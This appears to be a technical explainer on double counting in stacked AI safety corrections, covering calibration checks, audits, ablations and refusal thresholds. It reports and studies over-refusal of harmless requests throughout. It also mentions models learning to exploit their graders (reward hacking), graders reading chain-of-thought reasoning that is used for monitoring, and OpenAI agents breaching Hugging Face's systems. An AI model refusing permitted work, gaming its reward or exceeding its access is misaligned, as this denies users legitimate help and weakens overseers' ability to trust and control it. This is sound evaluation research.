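Each entry in the inventory needs the problem that the correction targets, the stage where it acts, its strength, and the data from which someone computed that strength. Suppose a safety classifier's original training data contain 1% harmful requests, and the language model behind it has its own refusal training. Part of the inventory might read:

| Correction | Target problem | Stage | Strength | Computed from |
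|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced sampler | Too few harmful examples | Drawing classifier batches | Harmful examples 99 times as likely | Original class counts |
| Class weight | Too few harmful examples | Classifier loss | 99 | Original class counts |
| Refusal examples | Model answers harmful requests | Fine-tuning | 500 conversations | Fine-tuning data before filtering |

The sampler and the class weight both aim to balance the classes, and the strength of each is based on the original counts. The sampler already makes the classes equally common, so a weight computed from its output would be 1. There may also be too many refusal examples if a filter has since removed harmless answers.

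Vague descriptions can hide the fact that two corrections have the same target. For example, one team might write "class imbalance" and another "missed harmful requests" for the same problem. Naming the quantity each correction should change, such as the share of the loss that comes from harmful examples, is safer. Auditors should also group entries by what they act on, since a KL penalty and an early stop can act on the same thing but may be listed under different problems.

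Ordinary engineering tools record much of this information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes MLflow, which logs the parameters and metrics of each run, and DVC, which links each version of the code to the exact data it used. These records can show that an engineer computed a class weight from one version of the data but trained on a resampled version.

Records can reveal double counting only if they link the weight to the data used to calculate it. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) warns that a missed dependency can lead to a governance decision based on a result from a different computation. If an engineer calculates a weight in a spreadsheet and types it into a configuration file, the file records the weight but not the counts used to calculate it.

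In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose signed records that tie a model file to its dataset versions, sampling policies, training scripts, configuration and logs. Those fields would cover both classifier entries in the example, but not the purpose of a setting or the data used to choose its value. The records would also store some settings, such as the learning-rate schedule, as hashes. An auditor can use a hash to check a value the developer discloses, but can't read a withheld value from it.

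*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a shift from editable logs to records that expose later changes. In *Atlas* (2025), Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller built a prototype that adds trusted hardware to protect confidential data, and tested it on two pipelines. A developer can use systems like these to prove that a weight was set to 99, but not that 99 was the right value.

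### Calibration intercept and slope

To check the inventory against the classifier's behaviour, an auditor needs a sample of live requests that reviewers have labelled harmful or harmless. The auditor then fits

log-odds(outcome) = a + b × log-odds(score)

where the outcome is the reviewer's label. A well-calibrated classifier has an intercept, a, of 0 and a slope, b, of 1. As Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, explain, a negative intercept means that scores are too high on average. A slope below 1 means that they are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means that they are too moderate.

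Corrections that multiply the reported odds by k add log k to every log-odds, so the fit gives an intercept of a = −log k and a slope of b = 1. If each class weight multiplies the odds by 99, as in the inventory example, one uncorrected weight gives an intercept of −4.6 and two give −9.2.

Experiments on medical models support the figure for one correction. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues simulated patients and balanced the training data by deleting common cases, duplicating rare ones, or generating synthetic rare ones. When 1% of patients had the condition, the median intercepts were −4.5 or lower. At 10%, where the formula predicts −2.2, they were −2.1 or lower. In real data on ovarian tumours, 19% of the training cases were malignant. The formula predicts −1.44 for that share, and the measured intercepts ranged from −1.32 to −1.50.

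These were logistic regressions with a single correction, so they don't confirm the derived value of −9.2. A large network trained for long enough may lose some of the effect of its class weights, which would bring the intercept closer to 0.

Stacked softening mainly changes the slope. If softened labels and ensemble averaging together halve every log-odds, the fit gives a = 0 and b = 2. Overfitting makes scores too extreme and pulls b below 1, as van den Goorbergh and colleagues found after duplicating cases or generating synthetic ones. Because the slope measures only the net effect, a slope near 1 could come from an overfitted classifier whose scores someone has softened.

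Researchers estimate the intercept in two ways, and an auditor needs to know which one a report uses. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues fixed the slope at 1 when estimating the intercept, whereas *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* describes fitting the two together. Suppose softening has halved the log-odds and most requests have about a 1% chance of being harmful. Those requests then score about 0.09. With the slope fixed at 1, the intercept is about −2.3, which looks like a leftover class weight of 10. Fitting both together gives an intercept of a = 0 and a slope of b = 2, which is the correct sign of softening.

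Even with a joint fit, an auditor should use a to count class weights only when b is close to 1. For example, if someone halves the log-odds and then adds log 99, the fit gives b = 2 and a = −9.2. That is −2 log 99, which would be counted as two class weights although there is only one.

Rounding scores can also ruin the fit. After two class weights, a request with a 10% chance of harm scores 0.999. A log that keeps two decimal places records this score as 1.00, which has infinite log-odds, so developers should store the raw scores.

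### Separating a double count from a change in traffic

A real change in the base rate also moves the intercept, a. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated when 1% of requests are harmful, and the share then falls to 0.1%. If harmful and harmless requests each look the same as before, the reported odds are about ten times too high, and a is −2.3.

The inventory lets an auditor predict how much of the intercept comes from corrections. When b is near 1,

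expected a = log(odds of harm in live traffic ÷ odds in the original data) − log(product of the uncorrected factors)

If harmful requests still make up 1% of traffic and the inventory lists two uncorrected factors of 99, the expected intercept is −9.2. If the inventory lists no uncorrected factors but the measured intercept is −4.6, a change in traffic could explain the difference only if harmful requests had fallen to about 0.01%. A random sample of 1,000 requests can test this, because it would contain about ten harmful ones at the old rate and probably none at the new one.

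The auditor can also score held-out examples taken from the original data before any resampling. A leftover class weight inflates those scores too, but a later change in traffic can't affect them.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a heart disease model that shows why the prediction is useful. Doctors developed the model on a group of patients in which 31% had the disease, then tested it at an Austrian hospital where 44% did. By the formula, the higher base rate should have moved the intercept to about +0.56. The measured intercept was −1.04, with a slope of 0.63, so something other than the base rate had made the predictions too high and too extreme.

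The formula assumes that only the proportions of harmful and harmless requests change. If many more people ask for recipes, a good classifier gives those requests low scores. The base rate falls, but the intercept hardly changes.

Balanced test sets can be especially misleading. If half the test requests are harmful, a classifier with one full class weight has an intercept of 0 and looks calibrated. A classifier with two full class weights has an intercept of −4.6, which an auditor might mistake for the effect of a single leftover weight.

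### Planned and achieved KL

For reinforcement learning, an auditor can compare the planned KL with the KL the run reached, and check which limit ended the run. In the earlier idealised example, a penalty or an early stop alone would have given a KL of 12.5 nats, but together they gave 5.0. The log would show that the run stopped at its time limit with the KL still rising and well below the planned value.

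The configured KL penalty may not work at all. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) found faulty implementations in several open-source projects and published algorithms. Training code estimates KL from answers the model samples. Changing the model changes both the estimate for each answer and how likely the model is to sample that answer, but the faulty code accounts only for the first effect.

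The consequence depends on the estimator. With the simplest one, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), the gradient averages to zero, so the penalty adds noise but no systematic pull towards the reference model. With another popular estimator, the code penalises KL(π_ref ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ π_ref), which pulls the model back but leads to a different optimum from the one the team planned. In a small experiment whose only goal was to reduce KL, KL increased with the first estimator.

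Both estimators' KL values can still be accurate, because the fault is in the gradient. The log of a run with the first fault would show KL growing as if there were no penalty. An auditor who saw a penalty and an early stop in the configuration might recommend removing the stop as a duplicate, even though it was the only limit that worked. Repairing the code can also create a double count if the team chose the stop while the penalty had no effect.

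### Refusals and rewards in the logs

To find overlapping refusals, an auditor needs to know which layers declined each harmless request. Most systems act on the first refusal, so a log of final outcomes shows only the layer that produced it. In the earlier example of a classifier placed before a model that already refuses, the classifier blocked 990 harmless requests, about 20 of which the model would have refused anyway. The developer can find this overlap only by recording the model's decisions on the requests the classifier blocked. The log also needs to include less visible interventions, such as the weakened answers that Fable 5 initially gave on some topics.

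For rewards, the log should include both what each automated grader reads and what it is meant to score. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that a new automated system found past training runs in which graders could read models' written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). These runs produced several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. This resembles the Gemini 4 Argon case, except that OpenAI found no clear sign that the reasoning had become less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

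Records can show that a reward reached the wrong text without showing how much difference it made. Redwood Research, in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. It noted that the affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts at tasks, but it couldn't tell how much of the training this figure covered, and OpenAI hadn't disclosed the scale of its reinforcement learning. Redwood argued that an influence too weak for OpenAI's tests to detect could still add up over a very large run.

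Tracing a habit through several kinds of records can narrow down its cause. OpenAI found that its models' goblin metaphors were concentrated in one personality. It took this as evidence that the personality's training was responsible, because a general internet trend would have spread the metaphors more evenly across traffic.

However, an automated search that finds no fault is weak evidence that none exists. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested detectors on six controlled runs in which models had learned to exploit their grader. Both versions of one detector missed three of the six.

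The table matches the main faults to the traces they should leave. The traces are mostly derived, and some have other possible causes.

| Fault | Trace in the inventory | Trace in scores or logs |
|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance corrected twice | Two strengths computed from the original counts | a near −2 log k, b near 1 |
| Scores softened twice | Softened labels and an ensemble, with no temperature fitted to the final output | b above 1, a near 0 |
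| KL penalty and early stop both at full strength | Each limit chosen with the other switched off | KL below plan and still rising when the run stops |
| Refusal examples sized before filtering | Number of refusals computed from unfiltered data | Higher share of refusals in the final data than planned |
| Classifier threshold ignores the model's refusals | Threshold chosen on all traffic | Few correct blocks among requests the model would answer |
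| One preference rewarded in two stages | Same reward twice, with a new reference model | Trait grows at each stage, and KL from the original model exceeds the sum of the stages |
| Change in base rate, not a double count | No uncorrected factor | a moves on live traffic but stays near 0 on the original data |

### Rare cases and missing labels

Because harmful requests are rare, finding enough of them takes a lot of labelling. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without it for a detailed calibration curve. At a base rate of 1%, a random sample would need about 20,000 requests to include 200 harmful ones.

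With the slope fixed at 1 and m harmful requests in the sample, the intercept's standard error is roughly 1/√m, or somewhat more if the classifier can identify many of those requests with near certainty. With 25 harmful requests, the 95% margin is about ±0.4, which is easily enough to distinguish an intercept of −4.6 from one of −9.2 but not to detect a leftover factor of 1.2. Estimating the slope takes more data than estimating the intercept alone, and *External validation of clinical prediction models* found simulations more reliable than rules of thumb for choosing the sample size.

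A larger problem is that reviewers often label only the requests that a classifier flags, which causes verification bias. Suppose a classifier flags 900 of 1,000 harmful requests and 990 of 99,000 harmless ones. If reviewers see only the flagged requests, they never find the 100 harmful ones it missed, and the classifier appears to catch every harmful request.

Reviewers can correct for this by also labelling a random sample of the unflagged requests. If they check 1 in 100, they will label about 981 requests and find one harmful request on average, which represents 100 in the full traffic. Finding none would put the estimated catch rate at 100%, and finding two would put it at 82%. Reviewers can usually get a steadier estimate by sampling more heavily just below the threshold and weighting each request by the inverse of its chance of being picked.

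Verification bias affects the intercept differently. If reviewers label every flagged request, the relation between score and outcome is still correct above the threshold, but the auditor has to guess whether it holds below the threshold. The bias is worse when reviewers choose cases for reasons other than the score. If they label only the blocks that users appeal, and people with harmless requests are ten times as likely to appeal as people with harmful ones, the odds of harm in the labelled sample are a tenth of what they should be. This lowers the intercept by 2.3, as a leftover class weight of 10 would.

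Medical data have the same limitation. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues' tumour study included only patients who had surgery, because doctors needed tissue samples to confirm the diagnosis. Its intercepts may not apply to patients whom doctors chose not to operate on.

### What outside auditors can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of access. Black-box access covers a model's outputs, grey-box access adds some of its internals, and white-box access extends to its weights and all its activations. Outside-the-box access covers training data, source code, documentation and logs. An inventory of corrections requires outside-the-box access, because an auditor with all of a model's weights might still not know how the developer computed a class weight. Developers decide what to share, and often allow only black-box access.

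Outside investigators may get only limited access even after a serious incident. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) describe the only outside investigation of how OpenAI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions agreed beforehand. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

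The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training methods, their key design choices and assumptions, and how they filtered their data. For models with systemic risk, providers must also describe alignment and fine-tuning and, where applicable, how the system's components feed into each other. A sufficiently detailed description of how the components feed into each other could reveal an overlap between corrections.

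The *Model Documentation Form* in the EU's voluntary Code of Practice suggests much less detail than an inventory needs. It recommends about 400 words on the stages of training, 200 on the reasons for key choices and 300 on data curation. It has no field for the strength of each correction or the data behind it. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request the form's contents, but companies that build on the model don't automatically receive the training description or the reasons for key choices. The public gets a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this summary should help people such as copyright holders exercise their rights.

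The AI Office can enforce the rules from August 2026 for new models and August 2027 for existing ones (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). An official who suspects double counting could ask which data a provider used to set each correction, since the Act already covers the assumptions behind key design choices. Providers could prove some of their answers with the cryptographic methods described in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which certify statistical properties of a dataset, possibly including its class shares, without revealing the examples.

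### Matched harmless prompts

An auditor who sees only answers can't fit an intercept or a slope, but can still measure false refusals. For example, the auditor could write pairs of harmless prompts that differ mainly in how much they resemble a harmful request, such as "Which cleaning products should I never mix?" and "Which paint colours should I never mix?" The difference between the two refusal rates estimates how much the resemblance affects refusals.

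Suppose a system declines 20% of the sensitive prompts and 5% of the ordinary ones. With 1,000 pairs, the 15-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, treating the answers within a pair as independent. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that outputs are enough for this kind of estimate. They trained 1,650 small classifiers and estimated the difference between each one's average predictions for two groups. With larger analysis models, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifiers' internals reduced it by 0.01 to 0.03. The classifiers were far simpler than a chatbot, but the auditor's task was similar.

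Auditors should send the prompts through ordinary accounts where they can. In another experiment by Goyal and colleagues, a developer secretly answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only the final predictions could detect the substitutions no better than chance.

Some systems also show which layer acted, for instance by notifying the user when they fall back to another model. The auditor can count those cases separately from refusals the model writes itself, and repeat the same prompts after each release. If the gap widens just after a developer announces a new classifier, that classifier is a likely cause. However, a single correction that is too strong can produce the same refusals as two overlapping ones, so the auditor would still need the developer's records to tell which it was.

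## Ablation experiments and setting thresholds on the whole system

Developers may suspect from records and scores that two corrections overlap, but to measure what each one adds, they have to remove it and run the system again, which is called an ablation. For two corrections, the most informative ablation is a factorial test, which runs the system with neither correction, with each one alone and with both. Researchers have run large factorial tests on fairness corrections and on edits to language models, but only small ones on refusals. The worked examples in this section are derived.

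### Four versions of one system

Suppose a developer sends harmless prompts to four versions of a model. Correction A is a set of extra refusal examples, and correction B is a reward for refusing.

| Version | False refusals | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1% | 0.010 | −4.60 |
| A only | 3% | 0.031 | −3.48 |
| B only | 4% | 0.042 | −3.18 |
| Both | 11% | 0.124 | −2.09 |

Corrections A and B have almost no statistical interaction on the log-odds scale, meaning that the effect of one on the log-odds barely depends on whether the other is present. A alone multiplies the odds of a false refusal by 3.1 and B alone multiplies them by 4.1. Applying both factors gives a rate of 11.3%, close to the measured 11%. The corrections do seem to interact when their effects are measured in percentage points, because A alone adds 2 points and B alone adds 3, which would give only 6% with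 both.

Two corrections produce double counting when each keeps its full effect. A team that analysed these results with logistic regression, which works in log-odds, would find no interaction and might wrongly conclude that the corrections are safe to combine. The team needs to ask instead whether 11% is more than it wanted.

The combined figure does help to show how the corrections relate:

| How A and B combine | Expected false refusals with both |
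|---|---|
| Only the stricter one has any effect | 4% |
| They act as separate layers and err independently | 5.9% |
| They both multiply the odds inside one model | 11.3% |

Distinguishing a 6% rate from an 11% rate takes about 490 prompts per version, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Estimating the interaction in log-odds takes far more, because with 490 prompts the version without corrections would produce only about five false refusals. The estimate would then have a 95% margin of ±1.2, or a factor of about 3 in the odds. Narrowing the margin to ±0.3 would take about 7,300 prompts per version.

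Checking for an overshoot takes less testing. A rate of 11% measured on 490 prompts has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, which is enough to show that the true rate is above a 4% limit.

### How much overshoot is too much

A limit on false refusals makes sense only relative to the harm that the corrections prevent. Suppose the four versions also answer 20%, 8%, 6% and 2% of harmful requests, and that 100 of every 10,000 live requests are harmful.

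| Version | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 99 |
| A only | 8 | 297 |
| B only | 6 | 396 |
| Both | 2 | 1,089 |

Adding A to B prevents 4 more harmful answers but causes 693 more refusals of harmless requests. This is worthwhile only if a harmful answer is at least 173 times as bad as a false refusal, and how much worse it is depends on the type of harm. If it is 100 times as bad, B alone is the best option.

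The false refusal rates in this calculation have to come from ordinary harmless requests, not from a benchmark such as OR-Bench.

### Combined fixes for unfair predictions

The largest factorial tests come from research on fairness, where developers can correct the training data, the training method or the finished predictions. In *Cascaded Debiasing*, Ghai, Mishra and Mueller (2022) tested nine such corrections separately and in 50 combinations of two or three, along with the uncorrected model. They ran each set-up on four datasets about income, credit, reoffending and bank marketing, and scored it on nine fairness measures and two measures of predictive performance.

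Applying more fixes usually made predictions fairer but less accurate. Two fixes tended to be fairer than one, although one did better in 44% of comparisons. Three were fairer than two only half the time, and their predictions were worse in 75% of comparisons. The share of group comparisons with a gap below 1% rose from 2% with no fixes to 12% with three.

The disadvantaged groups also did worse with the extra fixes. Their average F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 63% with no fixes to 49% with three. The score for privileged groups fell from 69% to 61%. On the income data, 13 set-ups narrowed the gap between men's and women's false negative rates, but 10 of them raised the rate for at least one group.

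Ghai and colleagues ran every fix at its default strength, whatever else was in the pipeline, which resembles a set-up where double counting would occur. However, their rankings used the absolute size of each gap, so a combination that reversed a gap would look the same as one that left it open. The rankings therefore can't show how many combinations failed by overshooting.

Later studies also found mixed results. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *The more the merrier*, concluded from simulations and German credit data that applying fixes at several stages can work better than a single fix. Souligne, Mixton-Garcia and Subbian (2026), in *FairSelect*, tested twelve fixes on artificial medical data and then on predicting strokes from the records of 11,160 patients with an irregular heartbeat. The table shows the average change in the gap between groups' error rates, so negative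 numbers are improvements.

| Data | Single fixes | Combined fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | −0.018 | −0.033 |
| Patient records | +0.072 | +0.163 |

On the artificial data, combining fixes nearly doubled the benefit. On the patient records, only 22% of single fixes and 26% of combinations narrowed the gap, and combinations did more than twice as much damage on average as single fixes. The best combinations still worked well. Reweighting the data and then training an ensemble cut one model's gap from 0.063 to 0.014, with little loss of accuracy.

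The difference may arise because the researchers built each artificial dataset around a bias that one of the fixes was designed to correct. Strokes were also twice as common among the test patients as among the development patients, so some fixes may have failed because the population changed. Either way, a combination of fixes that works on artificial data may not work in a real pipeline.

Limiting one correction to leave room for another doesn't guarantee a better result either. In *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026), researchers stopped a training-time correction once it had narrowed the gap to a chosen level, then adjusted the trained model's predictions. The results generally fell between those of the two methods used alone.

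### Different stages, order and compression

Placing each correction at a different stage may not prevent conflicts. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) used 30 combinations of defences for security, privacy and fairness to test the rule that defences applied at different stages don't conflict. The rule's balanced accuracy, which averages how often it was right about combinations that worked and ones that didn't, was 36%, compared with 50% for guessing.

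Duddu and colleagues' own method scored 86% by checking for two causes of conflict between defences. A later defence can override a change made by an earlier one, or it can remove something the earlier one relies on. For example, some owners mark a model by training it to respond oddly to a secret pattern, and training against manipulated inputs can erase that response. These conflicts leave a defence too weak, the opposite of double counting. They also describe cases in which one defence also provides the protection of another, so adding the second may be unnecessary.

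*Composable Interventions for Language Models* reports results for 417 combinations of methods for editing facts, removing dangerous knowledge and compressing a model so that it takes less compute to run. Most of the experiments used Llama-3 8B. The order of the methods often affected the results. When the researchers combined a common editing method with a pruning method that deleted a quarter of the model's parameters, the success of the edits differed by 0.24 between the two orders, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was almost identical in both orders, so a team that checked only general ability would have missed the difference.

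Compression often made the other changes less effective. With one editing method, using GPTQ to store the parameters at lower precision left an error of 0.42 on the edits, even when editing and compression were done in the better order. Another technique, AWQ, left almost no error at the same precision. Pruning a model could also make dangerous knowledge harder to remove afterwards, especially when the pruning was heavy. Compression isn't a safety correction, but developers often apply it late, possibly after the safety tests are complete.

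### Ablations of safety training

Ablations published with open training recipes mostly remove one component at a time. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for fine-tuning, reports that removing the safety data changed the safety average but left most skills about the same, and concludes that the safety data were largely independent of the rest. This is evidence about the safety data as a whole, but it can't show whether two safety corrections within the recipe overlap.

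Removing data also changes the proportions of what remains. In *AgentAlign* (2025), which trains AI agents to refuse harmful tasks, removing general data from other sources moderately raised both correct and false refusals. The researchers attribute this to the smaller share of harmless examples. The experiment was meant to test the removal of one ingredient, but it also strengthened the effect of another.

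A random control can help separate the effect of removing particular examples from the effect of having fewer examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) compares a filtered version of the Tulu data with a version that had examples removed at random. On one small model, random removal raised the success rate of an automated attack from 47.7% to 52.0%. A filter tested only against the full dataset would have had to offset that increase before it appeared to help.

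Comparing released checkpoints, the saved versions of a model from different stages of training, takes even less compute. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. On one benchmark of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose after preference training, and was 3.9% in the final chat model. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% and ended at 9.8%.

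These figures show that later stages can undo part of an earlier correction. But each checkpoint includes every earlier stage, as in the stepwise tests by Maini and colleagues, and the stages had goals besides safety. The comparison also doesn't show whether the later stages reduced false refusals, which could have justified some of the increase.

*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) reports a factorial test of two remedies for false refusals in models trained to resist attacks. One remedy changed the training weights on harmful examples, and the other augmented the training data. Each reduced false refusals, though augmentation also weakened safety. Combining them gave the best balance between safety and false refusals on both models tested. This is encouraging, but a single score for balance could hide an overshoot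 on one side.

Reporting both false refusals and successful attacks shows the tradeoff between them. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models trained without harmless examples had false refusal rates of up to 54.7%, and attacks succeeded 1.3% to 2.0% of the time. Adding 100 harmless examples greatly reduced false refusals, but attacks then succeeded 4.0% to 7.3% of the time.

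### Cheaper tests and what they miss

A full factorial test of k corrections needs 2^k versions of the model, so five corrections need 32 and seven need 128. Few developers could afford to retrain a large model that many times.

Small models make the test practical. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, studied five changes to the design and training of a model with about 51 million active parameters. None was a safety correction, but the experiment shows how the method works. One change, a gate on the attention mechanism, improved the model's text prediction when added alone, so someone who tested it only that way would have recommended it. Averaged over the combinations tested, however, it gave no benefit.

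Each configuration was run twice from different random starting points. An estimate based on the first set of runs had put the random variation between runs about six times too high, which hid several real effects. Refusal measurements also need repeated training runs, because sending more prompts to one trained model doesn't show how much another run would differ. Sengupta also cautions that the findings may not hold at larger scales. In safety training, a small model might show a double count that fades in a larger one, or a double count might go undetected in the small model because it barely learns to refuse.

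The study also saved money by using a partial design, running only 16 of the 32 combinations. Engineers choose such a subset so that each change is on in half of the runs and off in the other half, balanced against the other changes. Every run then contributes to every estimate. The drawback is aliasing, which means that some effects can't be separated from each other. In Sengupta's design, the interaction between any two changes was mixed with the joint interaction of the other three. The 16 runs also left out the version with no changes and every version with exactly two, so the study couldn't fill in the simple four-version table for any pair.

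Aliasing, where a design can't tell two effects apart, gets worse with fewer corrections. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) uses 8 of the 16 combinations of four components, which keeps each component's effect separate from the interactions between pairs. But a design of this kind can't separate the interaction between components A and B from the one between C and D. An auditor looking for double counting would know that some pair was interacting but not which one. The analysis also has to use log-odds, or two corrections with independent effects will appear to interact.

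Developers can also avoid repeating earlier training by starting each version from a checkpoint taken just before the corrections being tested. This works for two fine-tuning corrections, but it can't show how either one interacts with a pretraining filter, because every version was pretrained on the same filtered data.

A developer can switch off deployment layers without any training, so two trained models are enough to test all 16 combinations of one training correction and three layers. If the layers only block requests, the developer can calculate the result of each combination from a single pass that records every layer's decision. Layers that alter what the model writes, such as system prompts, need separate runs, as the test of seven safeguards on Vicuna showed.

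Ablation tests should use stored prompts, since switching off a live safeguard could expose people to harm. They can't show how the model would have turned out if its developers had trained it with a layer in place.

### The threshold that minimises cost

Once the corrections are in place, someone has to choose the score at which the classifier blocks. Let C_fp be the cost of blocking a harmless request (a false positive) and C_fn the cost of answering a harmful one (a false negative). If a request has probability p of being harmful, blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and answering it has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Blocking is cheaper when

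p > C_fp ÷ (C_fp + C_fn)

If a missed harm is ten times as bad as a false block, the threshold for blocking is 1/11, or about 9%. At a ratio of 1,000 it is about 0.1%, so each category of harm may need its own threshold. If sending blocked requests to a capable substitute makes a false block half as bad, the 10:1 threshold drops from 9% to about 5%.

The formula requires calibrated probabilities, and developers who overlook this can count the harm of a miss twice. An engineer who knows that missing a harmful example is ten times as bad as a false alarm may give harmful examples a weight of 10 in the training loss. If the classifier fits this objective, the weight multiplies its reported odds of harm by 10. Someone else may then lower the threshold to 1/11 for the same reason.

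| Weight on harmful examples | Threshold | True probability at which the system blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 1 | 1/11 | 9% |
| 10 | 1/11 | 1% |

Either step alone gives the intended 9% threshold. With both, the system blocks requests that have only a 1% chance of being harmful, and blocking such a request does, on average, ten times as much harm as it prevents. This factorial table also has no interaction, since each step divides the odds at which the system blocks by 10, whether or not the other is present.

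Someone can also make the opposite mistake by recalibrating the weighted scores, which removes the factor of 10, and leaving the threshold at 0.5. The system then blocks only when the true probability of harm is at least 50%, so the extra weight given to missed harm no longer affects the decision.

The threshold also has to account for the model's own refusals. In the earlier example, the model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and the odds of harm are 19.6 times lower among the requests it would answer than in all traffic. If the scores are calibrated on all traffic, the threshold must be 0.66 to block requests the model would answer once their true probability of harm reaches 9%. A threshold of 1/11 would block them at a probability of about 0.5%, or about 0.05% (one harmful request in 2,000) if the scores still include the training weight of 10.

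### Repairs in order

The order of repairs matters because each repair affects the next. Developers should first give every problem one owner, who decides which corrections address it and how strong they should be together. For example, the owner might decide to apply the 10:1 ratio for missed harm only in the threshold. An engineer could still weight the loss for another reason, such as faster training, but would have to record the weight so that someone removes its effect from the scores.

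The owner can then tune the corrections together. In the example where the false refusal rate is 11%, suppose the developer wants 4% but keeps both corrections because they stop different harmful requests. Reducing each correction's effect to about 56% of its original size in log-odds would reach the target. Correction A would then multiply the odds of a false refusal by 1.9 instead of 3.1, and correction B by 2.2 instead of 4.1.

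Real training won't follow that calculation exactly, so developers have to search for a good combination of strengths by experiment. With two corrections, testing five strengths of each separately takes 10 runs, but testing every pair takes 25. Developers can train fewer models by making only a few versions and trying many deployment settings on each. Some methods automate part of the search, like the learned sampler that corrected less when the loss was already balanced.

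*Pipeline Interventions* (Arunachaleswaran, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) presents a mathematical analysis of a related problem. In its model, people pass through stages such as school, college and work, and a planner divides one budget among changes to all the stages. The paper gives efficient methods for cases where each stage has few possible states. When stages can have many states, even approximating the best result for the worst-off group is computationally intractable. The model is much simpler than a safety pipeline, so developers should probably settle for a good combination of corrections rather than expect to find the best one.

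Calibration comes after tuning, because any later change in strength would move the scores again. The labelled sample should have the same mix of requests as live traffic and include only requests that the finished model would answer. At a base rate of 1%, calibrating on a balanced sample would make the estimated odds 99 times too high, so a threshold of 1/11 would block at a true probability of about 0.1%. After fitting the intercept and slope, the developer can set the threshold based on how bad each kind of error is, then check the whole system on fresh data.

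The whole system needs another check after any layer changes, even if the classifier stays the same. Suppose an update makes the model refuse 99% of harmful requests instead of 95%, with no change in its false refusals. The threshold of 0.66 on all-traffic scores should then rise to 0.91, because fewer of the requests the model would answer are harmful. Loosening the classifier also changes which requests reach the model. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier, for instance, the model's own false refusals on those topics could begin to affect users.

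A recheck should include compression, because it often weakened other changes to a model. Developers can also use the recheck to look for effects nobody predicted. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a system that compares a model before and after a change, proposes differences in behaviour and tests whether they are real. Its case studies include a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books. Developers would still need a fixed set of harmful and harmless prompts to measure whether refusals had changed between releases.
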